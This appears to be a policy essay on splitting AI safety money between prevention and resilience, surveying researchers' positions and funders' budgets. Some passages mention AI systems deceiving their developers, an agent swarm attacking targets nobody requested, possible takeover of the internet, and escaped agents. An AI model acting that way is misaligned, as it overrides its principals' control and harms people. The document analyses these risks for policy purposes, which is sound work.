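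Engineers in other fields learn from disasters, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has replied that people can still learn a lot from experiments and failures with weaker systems. For example, AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to study the problem. The disagreement is about whether those lessons will still apply to a system that people can't stop.

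Yudkowsky and Soares seem to expect the danger to last as long as somebody could build a superintelligence and nobody knows how to do it safely. This is an inference, supported by Yudkowsky's pessimism about a technical solution. In 2022 he wrote, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the problem of making AI share human goals (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

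On that view, a ban on superintelligence has to be kept up year after year. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 18% chance of collapsing within 20 years and a 63% chance within a century. So a ban needs either near-perfect enforcement or a technical solution that arrives while it holds. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute also sees a need to win over the public, and according to Astral Codex Ten, it believes people might be ready to oppose AI if someone made the case clearly. Spending on recovery has no role in this argument.

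### Deterring rivals and keeping AI from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describes three dangers. A rival state could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, terrorists could use AI to make weapons, or people could lose control of AI.

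Their main answer to rival states is deterrence. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any other that tried to dominate through AI, by secretly interfering with its model training or physically damaging its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Against terrorists they propose nonproliferation, or stopping dangerous AI from spreading. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard their models' weights, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse.

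Toner points out that they want to keep terrorists away from such models indefinitely, so they expect the danger of misuse to last and still put prevention first. As she reconstructs their reasoning, some people will certainly attempt attacks, society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. Society as a whole would presumably survive most such attacks, but the loss would be too great to accept.

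Mazarr, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the deterrence would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Spies would seldom know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no clear threshold for when to attack. A country that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block the attack meant to stop it.

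He fears that each side would watch the other so anxiously that it might attack by mistake. Deterrence would then create its own state risk, because the chance of a mistaken attack would add up for as long as the standoff continued.

### Buying an extra year or two

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the AI industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), which could outpace people's ability to control the results. Second, the breach at Hugging Face showed that a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

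Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now believes today's models offer plenty of evidence. He thinks companies could greatly reduce the danger if they gained "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels and used it to make AI systems follow their developers' intentions.

His plan begins with independent evaluators who work inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

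Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, treats the danger as a period to get through and calls the present the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". Semafor reports that he had earlier described powerful AI as an "adolescence" that humanity has to come through unscathed. He doesn't say when this period will end. He accepts that the risk will never reach zero, but he thinks the right choices can make it very small. He calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

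According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic decided on its own to postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

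Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model to improve future models during its first 14 days. Parekh (2026) notes in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the promise is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, not just slow down.

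Häggström supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. Only the legal version, with its longer waits, could therefore add the extra year that Amodei wants. Its 12 to 18 months is an upper limit, because companies could keep doing research with their older models during each wait.

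Christiano (2026) now wants more caution too. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he estimates that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even. He would probably slow AI development now, until society has the security and governance to stop it when stopping matters most. He thinks the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely.

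Discussions of AI risk spending often leave out resilience. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated how to divide money between two kinds of prevention, making AI safe and slowing it down, and chose to set all other options aside.

### Resilience as the main defence

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This year they replied to Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify "extraordinary" restrictions on what companies can sell. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government intervention extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that officials expect but haven't yet seen. An intervention also counts if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the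 harm, such as companies whose tools criminals misuse, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order.

Interventions with more of these features need stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive measure would also work. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before a model's release as mild and American controls on chip exports as modest. Licences that let governments decide which models anyone can publish would be much more extreme.

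Narayanan and Kapoor think resilience can usually take the place of prevention. Their main evidence is software that finds security flaws far faster than any person can. It has been free for years, so attackers could use it too, but defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier changes were painful. In the early years of internet attacks, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines. They also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

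For biological attacks, they want governments to tighten controls on what an attacker must do after getting knowledge from an AI system, such as buying materials and using specialised equipment. Much of this, like screening DNA orders, is prevention applied to society rather than to the AI.

*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes AI as an amplifier of existing risks. Pandemics and cyberattacks have no end date, so this implies a lasting danger, though the essay doesn't say so directly. It treats warnings of human extinction from AI as sincere but mistaken. Still, it says Amodei's fear of a swarm taking over the internet deserves study, and it criticises security researchers for neglecting such extreme cases.

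They also think the money needed is small. Before COVID-19, an international panel estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries, so a country of 50 million people would pay $50m to $100m a year. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations.

Toner also puts resilience first, but only against misuse by people. She expects the danger to come in waves, each with a new adaptation buffer in which to prepare. This implies a lasting need for resilience.

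Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his approach "defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, instead of speeding up or slowing down all technology. This suggests a contest between attack and defence with no obvious end, though that is an inference. Better defences would make many attacks survivable, but would do less against a superintelligence that could get around them.

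Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, states most clearly that the need for resilience will last. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he calls resilience "a permanent discipline". He says OpenAI's early team thought good outcomes depended mainly on making AI systems follow human intentions, but now sees this as only one part of the problem. The foundation is starting with biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people.

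Zaremba's definition is unusually broad because it includes making models safe, which counts as prevention in the sense used here. His historical examples also include prevention. Fire brigades limit fires that have already started, but building codes and insulated wires also prevent them. Independent laboratories made electrical products safer by testing them. His comparison is good evidence that dangerous technologies need permanent attention, but it doesn't show that most of the money should go to recovery.

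### Accidents as a normal condition

Brian Jackson, another RAND researcher, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Adding a safety device may create new interactions that nobody foresees. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects the same problems with AI agents connected to companies, power grids and transport. For example, an agent might order thousands of spare parts instead of one, and other firms' systems might react before anyone noticed.

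If Perrow is right, each further step in prevention could become harder or even backfire, and in that case a lasting danger favours resilience. His idea can also support simpler systems with more slack, which would both prevent accidents and limit them.

Jackson compares AI competition to a sprint followed by a marathon. A country may win the sprint to advanced AI and then lose the marathon because accidents offset the benefits. Suppose two countries each gain $100bn a year from AI. The winner of the sprint loses $95bn a year to accidents, while a runner-up that starts three years later loses 5% less, about $90bn. The runner-up overtakes the winner about six years after the winner's start, but it would never catch up if the accidents stopped after five years.

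So endurance matters more in a longer contest, but prevention that cut accident costs by 5% would give the runner-up the same advantage. Jackson recommends both kinds of spending. He suggests capping how many orders an agent can place in an hour, and keeping manual ways to run infrastructure when AI fails. He also wants data centres to be able to shut down one harmful system without turning off the others.

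Many of these measures work even if nobody knows whether a criminal, a foreign government or a faulty agent caused the damage. But companies may hesitate to pay for them if other people's carelessness can still harm them, so Jackson thinks they may need to cooperate or rely on governments to lead.

He treats AI accidents as a lasting problem, although he hopes they become less common. His worst scenario is a near-catastrophe that some companies or countries may not survive. He deliberately leaves out human extinction, and says his focus on recurring accidents isn't an argument against prevention.

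Mazarr's plan centres on resilience, including stronger infrastructure, disaster recovery and training people to keep working when systems fail. He combines this with restraint between the great powers. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. The United States and China could therefore promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while improving their intelligence gathering and continuing to invest in AI. He seems to expect a long transition with many serious but mostly survivable harms.

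Part of this plan conflicts with preparing for a loss of control. Mazarr wants countries to disperse, hide and harden their AI infrastructure so that a rival can't destroy it. Those measures would also make the infrastructure harder to shut down in an emergency, and Gruetzemacher's response plans depend on being able to shut it down.

### Does resilience excuse dangerous AI?

A common objection to resilience is that it lets companies build dangerous systems and leaves everyone else to cope. Economists call this moral hazard, when people take more risks because others bear the consequences. The affiliations and arguments of some supporters of resilience help explain the concern. Zaremba's foundation oversees an AI developer, Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies", and Jackson writes that resilience can support national racing towards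 more advanced AI.

Resilience could make an AI company less careful, in ways that depend on whether it has to pay for damage its AI causes. If it must pay when its AI damages a hospital, better backups at the hospital lower its bill, and it may then spend less on prevention. If it doesn't have to pay, the backups save it nothing, so they give it no new financial reason to be careless. But voters and officials who feel safe may stop demanding caution.

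The companies' carelessness would have to make failures a good deal more likely to cancel out the benefit of resilience against survivable ones. In the hospital example, backups that cut the damage from an attack by a fifth reduce the average loss from $50m to $40m a year. The public would be worse off only if carelessness raised the yearly chance of an attack from 5% to more than 6.25%, an increase of over a quarter.

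Any increase in the risk of unsurvivable failures is a loss. If the same carelessness raised the yearly risk of extinction by a quarter, from 0.5% to 0.625%, humanity's chance of lasting a century would fall from about 61% to about 53%, and the hospital backups would do nothing to offset it. The worst outcome would be that society copes well with small AI failures and therefore lets companies build something it can't survive.

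Supporters of resilience reply that people have already downloaded capable models, so hospitals need protection whatever companies do next. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that people on both sides support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, all of which put pressure on companies. Supporters add that governments can make AI companies pay for resilience and charge careless ones more, so that it adds to the cost of building dangerous AI instead of serving as an excuse for it.

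Prevention can serve companies' interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to go public. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while leading the field also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

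Both prevention and resilience spending can therefore give companies an excuse to take risks. The moral hazard objection is a good reason to make companies pay and to avoid treating success against small failures as proof of safety against large ones, but it is a poor reason to leave hospitals without backups.

### Does prevention fail once AI spreads?

The main objection to prevention is Toner's argument that governments can watch the few companies at the frontier but can't keep a given level of AI capability from spreading as its cost falls.

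She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium each year. At first, governments could guard a few enrichment plants. Eventually, they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. If a technical breakthrough suddenly made dangerous models cheap, a society that had spent everything on that barrier would have no other defense.

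One reply is that a barrier can be worth building even if it is temporary. In the hospital example, keeping the necessary AI away from criminals for one year saves about $49m, whether the danger would otherwise last five years or forever. The slow-wearing backup system is worth $44m if the danger lasts five years and $200m if it never ends. If both cost the same, a government should buy the delay when it expects the danger to end in five years, and the backups when it expects no end.

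So the common claim that lasting danger favours resilience is true when prevention only buys time. The example assumes that the danger ends on a fixed date. If the delay instead moved all five dangerous years one year later, it would save only about $7m.

Delay also helps more if people use it to prepare. Noahpinion suggests that slowing AI development could allow time to improve AI safety and security around biological laboratories. Toner accepts short delays for a similar reason. When she questions supporters of nonproliferation, she finds that many really want to hold capabilities back for only a year or two, because they expect very fast progress and worry about AI takeover. She thinks they argue for permanent controls against terrorists because that sounds more respectable. If she is right, part of this dispute arises because people don't say how long they expect the danger to last.

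Another reply is that the objection applies only to controlling access to AI, not to all prevention. Companies can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, and DNA suppliers can refuse suspicious orders, without controlling who uses AI. Toner also exempts the danger of AI takeover from the objection, because controls on advanced chips can still limit who builds the most powerful systems.

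That exemption may not last, however, because a superintelligence capable of killing everyone is also a fixed level of capability. If the cost of reaching it fell like the cost of other AI capabilities, more people could build one each year, and a ban would need increasingly strict enforcement. Toner doesn't make this argument, but it follows from her distinction. It supports using any delay to look for a lasting solution, because repeating the delay would become harder.

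### Expected duration and recommended spending

People's recommendations are only loosely related to how long they expect the danger to last. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the danger of terrorist misuse to persist, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban with no fixed end, yet both put prevention first. Recommendations are more closely related to what people think society could survive. Those who focus on extinction or takeover favour prevention, while those who focus on attacks and accidents mostly favour resilience, except where they think a single attack would be intolerable.

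| Position | Failures that society could survive | Expected length of the danger | Where the money should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | None involving superintelligence | Until someone can build it safely (inferred) | Stopping anyone from building it |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Most terrorist attacks (inferred), perhaps not a loss of control | Indefinite for misuse | Deterrence, chip tracking, security for models |
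| Amodei | Large cyberattacks, perhaps not later failures (inferred) | A dangerous passage, then a very small risk (partly inferred) | Safety research, evaluators, slower development |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Nearly all (inferred) | Lasting (inferred) | Cybersecurity, screening, pandemic preparation |
| Toner | Most misuse, if society prepares in time | Repeated waves of new threats (inferred) | Defences built during each adaptation buffer |
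| Buterin | Many attacks, given better defences (inferred) | No obvious end (inferred) | Technologies that favour defenders |
| Zaremba | Most, with the right institutions (inferred) | Permanent | Biological and cyber defences, model safety, research on young people |
| Jackson | Frequent accidents, with extinction set aside | Lasting, perhaps with declining risk | Limits on agents, fallbacks, emergency planning |
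| Mazarr | Most harms during the transition (inferred) | A long, gradual transition | Resilience, intelligence, AI investment, mutual restraint |

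## How is AI safety money now split between prevention and resilience?

By a rough estimate from what funders publish, about a quarter of the money that the main charitable and government funders have recently committed goes to resilience, and most of the rest goes to prevention. Nobody seems to have measured the split directly. The resilience share could be as low as 9% or as high as 33%, depending on how one classifies a few large programmes. It would exceed half if the estimate included, at face value, the free and subsidised AI that companies have promised to defenders.

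The figures closest to a field-wide total come from the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum that covers 11 funders. They add up to about $550m given in 2025 and $1.8bn expected in 2026. The 2026 sum is about 0.006% of US GDP, whereas optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the simulations of Jones's model.

Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses. For example, its $350m for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is based on a $177m rise in the total on Longview's website in the first half of the year. Some money also appears twice, since funders give through one another. Adding the totals raised by grant recipients would count some money again. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised more than $30m in 2025 from at least five funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and three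 of those funders are in the bulletin. The bulletin lists money by funder, not by purpose, so the split has to come from the funders' own records.

### A rule for sorting the money

The estimate sorts each programme by what it acts on:

- Prevention acts on AI systems, the companies that build them or people's access to them. Examples are research on making AI follow its developers' intentions, tests of new models and laws that bind AI companies.
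- Response covers measures such as shutting down an escaped agent.
- Resilience acts on the rest of society. DNA screening, outbreak detection, vaccines and repairs to hospital software all belong here.
- Some programmes serve several of these purposes, and their funders don't publish an amount for each. Work that informs every kind of spending, such as tracking AI progress, also goes here.

Outbreak detection and vaccines count as resilience here because a country has to build them before an attack and they also protect it against natural disease. They could instead count as response, since they stop an attack from growing, but that would leave prevention's share unchanged.

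### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives far more than any other funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals, from which the shares follow:

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share |
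|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168m | $30m | 15% |
| 2025 | $351m | $65m | 16% |
| 2026 | Over $1bn expected | Over $150m so far | 13% to 18% |

The last share is a range because the biosecurity figure covers only part of the year. Both budgets grew at least fivefold in two years, but the split between them hardly changed.

Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying partly because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. It also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them, since organisations need time to hire and expand. At this one funder, a shorter expected wait for transformative AI came with much more money for both prevention and resilience, and no clear shift between them.

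Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants went to prevention. It approved $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and $10m towards an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Redwood Research will get more than $70m over two years. It studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be deceiving their developers, so part of its work could count as response. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and serves several purposes, will get $68m over three years. None of these grants is for resilience, but Coefficient Giving picked them as examples and they may not be typical.

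The split may also reflect how few people make the decisions. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. Its technical AI safety team gave out $140m last year with three investigators, or about $47m each, according to the blog The Counterfactual. Investigators with that workload have a reason to make large grants to groups they already know, which would tend to preserve the existing split.

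The Counterfactual argues that a field of a few thousand people can't absorb billions of dollars in research money, and proposes spending it on media campaigns and political organising instead. This spending would still count as prevention under the rule, because it aims to win laws that bind AI companies.

### Smaller funds and public money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, allocated about $34m to 89 organisations in 2025. About $29.4m (86%) went to organisations that work mainly on AI and $2.6m (7%) to those that work mainly on biosecurity. Some organisations do both, so the AI figure could be anywhere from $28.2m to $30.6m. Work on all other global catastrophes received about $160,000, although the fund used to give more to general disaster resilience and reducing the risk of nuclear war.

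Tallinn's AI priorities listed in the bulletin include speed limits and certification for data centres, which are prevention, and off-switches, which are closer to response. The estimate counts the fund's AI money as prevention because most of it seems to go there.

In July, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced $100m over five years for the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. One of the funding's three aims is to protect power grids, water systems and hospitals against AI-enabled threats, which is resilience. The other two, reducing the security risks of the technologies themselves and helping governments write rules for them, are mostly prevention. Hewlett hasn't said how much each aim will get.

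In Britain, public money now leans towards resilience. The government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds independent research on making AI follow human intentions. A $7.5m contribution from OpenAI in February brought the fund to more than £27m, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That total counts as prevention spending and excludes the cost of the institute's own staff, who test new AI models.

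In October the British government put £100m into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, or $134m according to Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to the government announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. On these figures, the lab gets nearly four times as much as the Alignment Project.

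### What the OpenAI Foundation means by resilience

The OpenAI Foundation has made the largest pledge, $25bn for AI resilience and curing diseases, but has not set a split between the two or an end date. It gave little until recently, about $7.6m in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That included $1m for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on keeping very capable AI aligned.

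In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* in March, the foundation's chair, Taylor, promised at least $1bn over the following year across four programmes: life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and communities. By the middle of the year, Zaremba was finalising more than $130m in AI resilience grants.

Much of the foundation's other money has nothing to do with dangerous AI:

- In April it announced $100m for life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease.
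- In August it gave $100m to a group that widens access to hepatitis C treatment, its largest single gift at the time, according to Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales*.
- In September it committed more than $125m to public health data, as Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explain.
- In October it gave $50m to 163 community nonprofits, listed in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

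Together these come to at least $375m, nearly three times the AI resilience grants. Counting the whole $25bn as money against AI risk would therefore be a serious mistake. But even a tenth of it would be $2.5bn, more than twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year, so the foundation's eventual choice could decide the whole field's split between prevention and resilience.

The label "AI resilience" is also misleading. One of the four areas in Zaremba's programme is model safety, which includes independent testing and alignment research and counts as prevention under the rule. Another area is research on young people, which is mostly about learning and development and fits none of the classes well. Taylor's list in March didn't include cyberattacks, so the label came to cover more within a few months.

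The biological area also mixes purposes. Zaremba wants to keep dangerous materials and expertise away from attackers, detect outbreaks sooner, and pay for protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These measures count as resilience when they act on laboratories, suppliers and buildings, but any money spent on stopping AI models from giving out dangerous expertise would count as prevention.

The foundation's $17.2m grant to SecureBio, a nonprofit that monitors for new pathogens, is easier to classify as resilience. It will help SecureBio expand its monitoring and produce results faster. SecureBio's *building a three day early warning* argues that the world needs defences that don't depend on any single company's safeguards. SecureBio also does prevention work by testing AI models, including OpenAI's, but it says that the grant pays only for detection and won't influence what it says about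 any company's models.

Other labels are equally loose. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI uses "societal resilience" for helping institutions prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Britain's AI minister presented the AI Biosecurity Lab as a way to lead the world in "AI safety and security", although its first tasks are detection and medicines. Searching budgets for the word "resilience" would therefore count some prevention spending and miss some resilience spending.

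### The split, counted each way

The next table applies the rule to these funders. It counts commitments rather than one year's spending, because Coefficient Giving's totals include grants that last two or three years. It converts pounds at $1.34 and leaves out the undivided $25bn pledge.

| Programme | Amount | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI (2026, expected) | $1,000m | Prevention |
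| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity (2026 so far) | $150m | Resilience |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab, public money | $134m | Resilience |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | $130m | Several |
| Hewlett Foundation | $100m | Several |
| UK Alignment Project | $36m | Prevention |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI (2025) | $29m | Prevention |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, biosecurity (2025) | $3m | Resilience |
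| Survival and Flourishing Fund, other (2025) | $2m | Several |

AI safety funding totals about $1.58bn, of which 67% goes to prevention, 18% to resilience and 15% to programmes that serve several purposes. No programme is mainly for response, which matches Gruetzemacher's complaint that hardly anyone works on managing a loss of control.

The result depends on how the mixed programmes count:

| Treatment of mixed programmes | Prevention | Resilience | Neither |
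|---|---|---|---|
| All prevention | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Equal money for each area | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| All resilience | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The middle row assumes that the OpenAI Foundation divides its $130m equally among its four areas. Biological and cyber work then add $65m to resilience, model safety adds $32.5m to prevention, and the work on young people counts as neither. The row counts a third of Hewlett's money as resilience and the rest as prevention. Both splits are guesses, since neither funder has published the real shares. Counting the OpenAI Foundation's programme entirely as resilience instead of entirely as prevention changes the result by eight percentage points.

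Some people would leave out the biosecurity grants from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because natural pandemics would justify such work even if AI didn't exist. If those grants are left out and every mixed programme is counted as prevention, resilience's share of the money falls to 9%.

Counting two other funders from the bulletin would also lower the share. Longview expects to move about $350m this year, and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, about $100m. The table omits them because neither publishes enough detail to classify its spending, and because some of Longview's money may come from donors already counted. If all $450m were new money for prevention, the middle estimate would drop from 24% to 19%.

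The commitment to the British biosecurity lab moved the figure even further in the other direction. Without it, the middle estimate would be 17%, seven percentage points lower. Because the field is so small, the split partly reflects what a handful of people decided in one year.

### Offers of AI instead of money

In September, OpenAI committed $1bn to help operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). The commitment is six months of subsidised access to its tools, not cash (Exame, *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the British biosecurity lab up to £200m ($268m), mostly in credits for using their models.

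All of this counts as resilience under the rule. Including it at face value would raise the middle estimate of resilience's share from 24% to 58%. But a company sets the price of its own model and may spend much less than that to run it, and nobody yet knows how much of the offer defenders will use. Including it at a tenth of face value would raise the share to 30%.

Access to a model also doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes the flaws it finds. Exame describes a project in which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits look for flaws in open-source software. On 25 October, its public dashboard showed 1,995 findings in 68 software projects. The team had written 679 patches, and the projects had accepted 466 of them. Some findings may turn out to be minor, and an accepted patch still has to reach every computer that runs the software.

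The patches also need checking. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes that projects had accepted and found 21 new faults, though it says none of them broke a security protection. A grant that paid volunteers to review patches might therefore do more good than the same sum spent on model access.

### What the estimate leaves out

AI companies don't appear to publish how much they spend on safety internally, and that spending could easily exceed the charitable total. Only scattered details are public. OpenAI once assigned a quarter of its product engineers to finding and fixing flaws in its own systems, and it has extended the monitoring of its advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. Under the rule, this work is mostly prevention, with some response.

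If AI companies together had 1,000 people working on safety at $1m each, including computing, adding that $1bn to prevention would cut resilience's share from 24% to 15%. (The Counterfactual puts most senior researchers' pay at $500,000 to $1m.) The companies' safety spending would be hard to measure even with full access to their accounts, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

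Counting ordinary protection against cyberattacks and disease as resilience would have the opposite effect, probably a much larger one, and would give resilience most of the money. In the middle estimate, prevention gets about $780m more than resilience. America's medical stockpile alone had a budget of about $600m a year before the pandemic, and the security budgets of the world's banks, hospitals and governments are many times the remaining $180m.

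Whether to count budgets that existed before anyone worried about AI agents depends on what the figure is for. They don't show what AI funders consider important, so an estimate of those priorities should leave them out. An estimate of how well protected a country is should include any defense that would work against an AI-assisted attack. A stock of anthrax drugs, for example, would help if the attacker used anthrax, but not against a newly designed virus.

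Ordinary spending also protects some organisations far better than others. Zaremba notes that large companies can pay for strong cyberdefences themselves, and plans to concentrate on organisations that can't. A bank's security budget counts towards the national total for resilience but doesn't protect a rural hospital with one IT technician.

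## How should a budget be divided when nobody knows whether the danger will end?

Funders can't know whether AI danger will last five years or forever, and their spending may partly determine how long it lasts. They can still choose sensibly, because the choice often depends only on whether the chance of lasting danger is above or below some threshold.

### How sure a planner needs to be

Suppose the slow-wearing hospital backup system costs $100m. By the earlier calculation, it is worth $44m if attacks stop after five years and $200m if they never stop. If a planner thinks there is a 30% chance that they never stop, the system is worth 70% × $44m + 30% × $200m, or about $91m, and the planner shouldn't buy it. At a 50% chance, it is worth $122m and the planner should buy it. The system is worth more than it costs when the chance is above about 36%.

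| Price of the system | Break-even chance of endless danger, if ready at once | If it takes 3 years to build |
|---|---|---|
| $50m | 4% | 20% |
| $100m | 36% | 50% |
| $150m | 68% | 80% |

An official who thinks there is a 40% chance that the danger will never end and one who thinks the chance is 90% should both buy a $100m system that is ready immediately. If the system takes three years to build, they should make different decisions about buying it.

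The planner needs to estimate how long the danger will last only if the hazard rate for attacks is between 2.5% and about 11% a year. Below that range, the $100m system isn't worth buying even if the danger never ends. Above it, the system pays for itself within five years.

Most people don't think the danger will last either exactly five years or forever, so a planner can instead assume a constant chance each year that it ends. This chance works like extra depreciation. The system saves $10m a year when new, and the discount and depreciation rates add up to 5%, so its value is $10m / (5% + the yearly chance of ending). At a price of $100m, the system is worth buying if that chance is below 5% a year, which means the planner expects the danger to last more than 20 years.

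### Paying to end the danger

Money can also go towards ending the danger. For the hospitals, this might mean research into software that no AI system can break into. For superintelligence, it would mean finding a reliable way to keep such a system under human control. This is a form of prevention, but its value depends on the length of the danger in a different way, because it aims to shorten the danger.

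Without any defences, attacks on the hospitals cost $50m a year on average. If they would otherwise continue forever, ending them in five years saves the losses from year five onwards:

saving = ($50m / 3%) × e^(−3% × 5) = about $1,430m

Each percentage point that a research programme adds to the chance of ending the danger is worth about $14m. A $100m programme has to add about seven points to pay for itself.

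Nobody has a good way to estimate how many points a programme would add, so a planner might reasonably hesitate. But software that AI can't break into would also protect banks, water companies and hospitals abroad, while the backup system protects only the hospitals that own it. If attacks on all these organisations together cost $500m a year, each point would be worth about $143m, so a $100m programme would be worth funding even if it added only one point.

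The value of trying to end the danger also depends on how likely it is to end anyway. With a constant yearly chance of ending, the losses still to come are $50m / (3% + that chance). Raising the chance from zero to 1% a year saves about $417m, but raising it from 20% to 21% saves only $9m. People who expect the danger to last indefinitely therefore have the most to gain from trying to end it, unless they think nothing could end it.

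The same reasoning applies to failures that nobody survives. At a risk of 0.5% a year, humanity has a 61% chance of lasting a century. If the danger ended after five years, the chance would be about 98%. Raising the probability of that early end by one percentage point therefore adds about 0.37 points to the chance of lasting the century. Ordinary prevention that cut the yearly risk by a fifth for the whole century would add 6.4 points. To match that, a programme to end the danger would have to raise the probability of the early end by about 17 points.

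### When success makes resilience less valuable

Ending the danger lowers the value of resilience that the government has already bought. If attacks stop after five years, the backup system is worth $44m instead of $200m. The government loses $56m on the purchase but avoids $1,430m of losses.

Resilience also reduces the value of trying to end the danger, just as it reduces the value of ordinary prevention. A government that owns the system gains about $12.8m from each added point, compared with $14.3m for a government without it. The two are therefore partly substitutes.

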